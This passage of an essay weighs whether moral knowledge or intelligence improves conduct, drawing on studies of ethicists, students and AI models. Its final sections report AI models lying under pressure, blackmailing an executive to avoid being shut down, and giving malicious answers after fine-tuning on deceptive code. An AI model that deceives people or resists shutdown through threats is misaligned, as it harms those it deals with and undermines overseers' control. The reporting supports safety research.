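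Price could reply that the emails are a poor test of his view, because everyone already knows that students deserve an answer, and a lifetime studying theories of obligation may not make this any clearer. The groups' opinions differed most about eating meat, and the ethicists' reported conduct on this also differed a little. Of the ethicists, 27 per cent said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and 13 per cent of other professors. But when asked about one particular dinner, which is harder to misreport, the ethicists were no less likely than other philosophers to say they had eaten it.

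Schwitzgebel and Rust think the evidence is now strong enough to reject the view that ethicists behave better on average, but they are less sure why ethicists don't. Reflection might have no effect, or it might do about as much harm as good, since people skilled in argument can also justify bad conduct to themselves, such as keeping a library book. Schwitzgebel had found earlier that ethics books go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. People with weak moral feelings might also be drawn to ethics, and studying it might bring them up to the average. Studying ethics could then improve conduct even if ethicists behave no better than other people, just as doctors can help patients who are no healthier than people who never see one.

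Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019, with 417 professors and a response rate of 29.5 per cent. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on nearly every issue, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers had more lenient views than their colleagues. Meat was again the exception. Ethicists condemned eating it more often than other professors did and reported eating less of it.

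In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) extended the survey to mainland China and added questions about Confucian virtues, such as keeping appointments. They too found no significant difference on most issues. Their sample is weak because only 368 of the 4,482 professors they contacted replied, and ethicists replied at almost three times the rate of the others. If conscientious people are more likely to answer surveys, this sample could hide a real difference between the groups or create a false one.

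Hou and colleagues compare their results with the teaching of Wang Shouren, a Ming dynasty Confucian philosopher who held that anyone who fails to act on a moral truth does not really know it. Wang could say that the professors who ignored their students only thought they knew this was wrong. That reply would make his doctrine true by definition, so no survey could refute it.

### Students who heard an argument

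Professors are not assigned to their subjects at random, so comparing those in different subjects can't show what moral reflection does to a person. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, ran an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the discussion groups spent one week's class on an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, and the rest on one by Singer about giving to charity. Each group read its article and then discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant.

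The researchers obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made at campus restaurants. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had discussed charity. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

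The result is more credible because the three researchers had disagreed about what would happen. Cokelet and Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating meat, expected students to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel, drawing on his studies of ethics professors, expected no detectable change.

Still, every assistant who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian, and students could also watch a film with scenes from factory farms. They might have been copying a teacher they liked or reacting to the film rather than to the argument. In a second experiment, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, used assistants with a variety of diets and showed the film in only half of the classes. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not they had seen the film. Receipts were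 available for only 113 of these students. The share of their larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, but did not change among 226 students who were not taking the courses. The fall in purchases may have been larger among those who saw the film.

These experiments come closer than the surveys to testing whether moral learning changes conduct, and they support the tendency claim if eating less factory-farmed meat is an improvement. But the researchers picked a favourable case, because a student who decides against meat can act on the decision at every meal, and many of the students were probably already thinking of eating less of it.

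The experiments also can't show that reason moved anyone by itself. Hutcheson would say the class only directed the pity the students already felt.

If a fifty-minute class can change what students eat, it is odd that years of study seem to change professors so little. One explanation is that the effect wears off. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and others with 215 economics students at Occidental College, some of whom spent about 55 minutes learning how meat affects the climate and their own health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of these students' purchases, then returned to nearly its old level by the end of the year. Some of them may have been thinking mainly of their own health, in which case the experiment partly measured self-interest.

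### Intelligence and cooperation

A superior mind would reason better than we do as well as know more, so how intelligence affects people's conduct when nobody is teaching them ethics also matters. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) studied 792 people from across a British university who played games for money. In the best known of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 48 units. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 50 and the other player 12. If both cheat, each earns 25.

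Cheating always earns more in a single round, but in this experiment each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 units each. A player who cheated in the first round, and whose partner then cheated in every later round, could expect only 50 + (3 × 25) = 125, even if he kept cheating.

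The researchers divided players into groups by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them. The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the high scorers came to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the low scorers stayed at about 40 per cent.

The more intelligent players don't seem to have been kinder. Afterwards, the researchers asked the players whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, and found no significant difference between the groups. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, increased cooperation, but only for a time. So the experiment mainly measures how well intelligence serves long-term self-interest, which would have led Kant's devils to play the same way.

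Cooperation is in a player's self-interest here only because a cheated partner can retaliate. Against a partner who always cooperated, a player who always cheated could expect 4 × 50 = 200 units, compared with 192 for cooperating. A superior mind might often deal with partners who can't retaliate or don't notice the cheating. In a related experiment, reported in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew that the partners were less intelligent.

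Self-interest may not explain everything, however. Proto and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people played a trust game only once. One player sent money to another, who decided how much to send back. The more intelligent players sent more, and they returned more to partners who had been generous to them. A player gains nothing by returning money when the game is played only once, so they seem to have cared about fairness, or at least about repaying a favour.

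### Intelligence and psychopathy

People with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate others, tend to score slightly lower on standard intelligence tests. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of studies that had measured both and found a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. An early clinical description of psychopaths, by Hervey Cleckley in 1941, had listed good intelligence among their traits, which fits the evil genius familiar from fiction.

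If both traits follow bell curves, a correlation this small means that the more intelligent of two people picked at random has about a 52 per cent chance of also being the less psychopathic (1/2 + arcsin(0.07)/π). The chance would be 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated. So if "knowing more" means being more intelligent, and "better" means less psychopathic, the proportional claim is wrong for nearly half of all pairs.

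The results also differed between traits. Higher intelligence went with more of the traits psychologists call interpersonal, such as superficial charm, and with fewer of the affective ones, such as lack of empathy. The correlation with antisocial personality disorder, which doctors diagnose mainly from behaviour, was −0.13, somewhat stronger than the overall figure. A separate review, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, covered 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism and found that none of the three had any meaningful relation to intelligence.

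These reviews cover general intelligence and not moral knowledge, so Price could accept their findings. The findings are harder to reconcile with the view that a mind becomes kind just by becoming more intelligent. However, intelligence doesn't seem to make people callous either.

### Moral judgement and conduct in AI systems

AI systems allow a more direct test in one respect, because researchers can give the same questions and temptations to many systems of different ability. They can test a system's moral judgement by asking it what the right action would be, and separately test its conduct by putting it in a situation where it has to act.

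An early sign that AI models might gain knowledge without behaving better came from *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues. They combined each model's results on general tests into a single capability score and checked which safety test scores rose with it. More capable models did much better on questions about ethics, but not correspondingly better on a test of how they behaved in text-based adventure games, where a player can get ahead by lying or harming others.

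In most later studies, moral judgement improves with capability, at least if we measure it by agreement with human opinion. In 2025 Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 language models dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Among models whose designs are public, the larger ones made choices closer to people's. But newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models applied some principles more rigidly than people do.

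In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues measured models' knowledge and honesty separately, and found that larger models knew more of the right answers but were not more honest about them. They first asked each model a plain question to find out what it believed. They then gave it a reason to say something else, such as a job defending a company's reputation, and counted it as lying if it contradicted its earlier answer.

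Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested more serious misconduct the same year, in *Agentic Misalignment*. They had sixteen models handle email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4, then one of the most capable models available, blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. These models may have been amoralists, or they may have had a moral motive that another motive outweighed. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure doesn't show how often such a system would misbehave in ordinary use.

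Conduct can also change when a model has learned nothing new about morality. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as offering harmful advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The wider change did not appear when the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, so it apparently came from the deceit in the examples and not from the code itself.

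Later experiments by Edward Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), make it less likely that the extra training had simply damaged the model. They trained smaller models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as bad medical advice. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, while 99 per cent were coherent. Coherence is a low standard, since a model that writes clear sentences could still have become worse at mathematics. But the models had plainly kept much of their ability while their conduct changed a great deal, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

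The same result gives some support to the view that values are connected to one another. A model that learned to deceive programmers also became worse in ways nobody had trained it to, which suggests that its good conduct in different areas may have had a common source. A common source would not show that good conduct is connected to intelligence, however.

Even where more capable AI models behave better, we can't conclude that capability is the cause, because developers also train their models to behave well. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett attribute the agreement between capable models and human moral opinion largely to this training. They say that equally capable models without it do not show the same agreement.

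A fairer test would compare models of different ability that had received the same moral training. The more capable ones might well behave better, because they would understand more quickly what their trainers wanted. But they would presumably also learn bad conduct more quickly if someone taught it to them.

### Whether people expect a clever machine to be good

Myers and Everett also tested whether people assume that a more intelligent machine is a more moral one. They ran nine experiments with 3,895 people, most of whom read about an invented AI system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In some versions, experts had rated OmegaAI or Tom as very high or very low in intelligence. In others, a breakthrough suddenly made OmegaAI or Tom far more intelligent. Tom's breakthrough was a pill. People consistently rated the more intelligent agent as more moral, although they had read nothing about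 its morals.

This might have been because people took "intelligence" to include good judgement. So in later experiments Myers and Everett told participants that the word meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They also separated moral competence, which covered understanding moral rules, foreseeing good and bad results, and explaining why an action was wrong, from moral motivation, which covered wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair.

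People expected a more intelligent agent to be more competent and more morally motivated. The effect on competence was larger, and that expectation is reasonable, since an agent that is better at reaching its goals probably predicts the effects of its actions better. The expectation about motivation has much less support, because the definition of intelligence left the agent's goals open. Yet when an agent's intelligence suddenly increased, people's ratings of its moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation for OmegaAI and about half as much for Tom.

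Few of the participants can have been following an argument like Price's. They also made the opposite inference, rating an agent as more intelligent after a breakthrough had made it more moral, and this effect was stronger. The halo effect, in which one good quality makes people expect others, would explain both inferences. Some participants may also have been thinking of the AI systems they use, whose makers train them to be both capable and polite.

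When Myers and Everett asked directly how a great increase in intelligence would change OmegaAI, participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These answers are compatible, since we can trust a surgeon more than a first-year student and still know that she could do us more harm. But participants' trust depended more on how much they expected the machine's moral motivation to grow than on its moral competence. Someone who infers that motivation from intelligence alone would trust an equally capable machine just as much, even if nobody had trained it to behave well.
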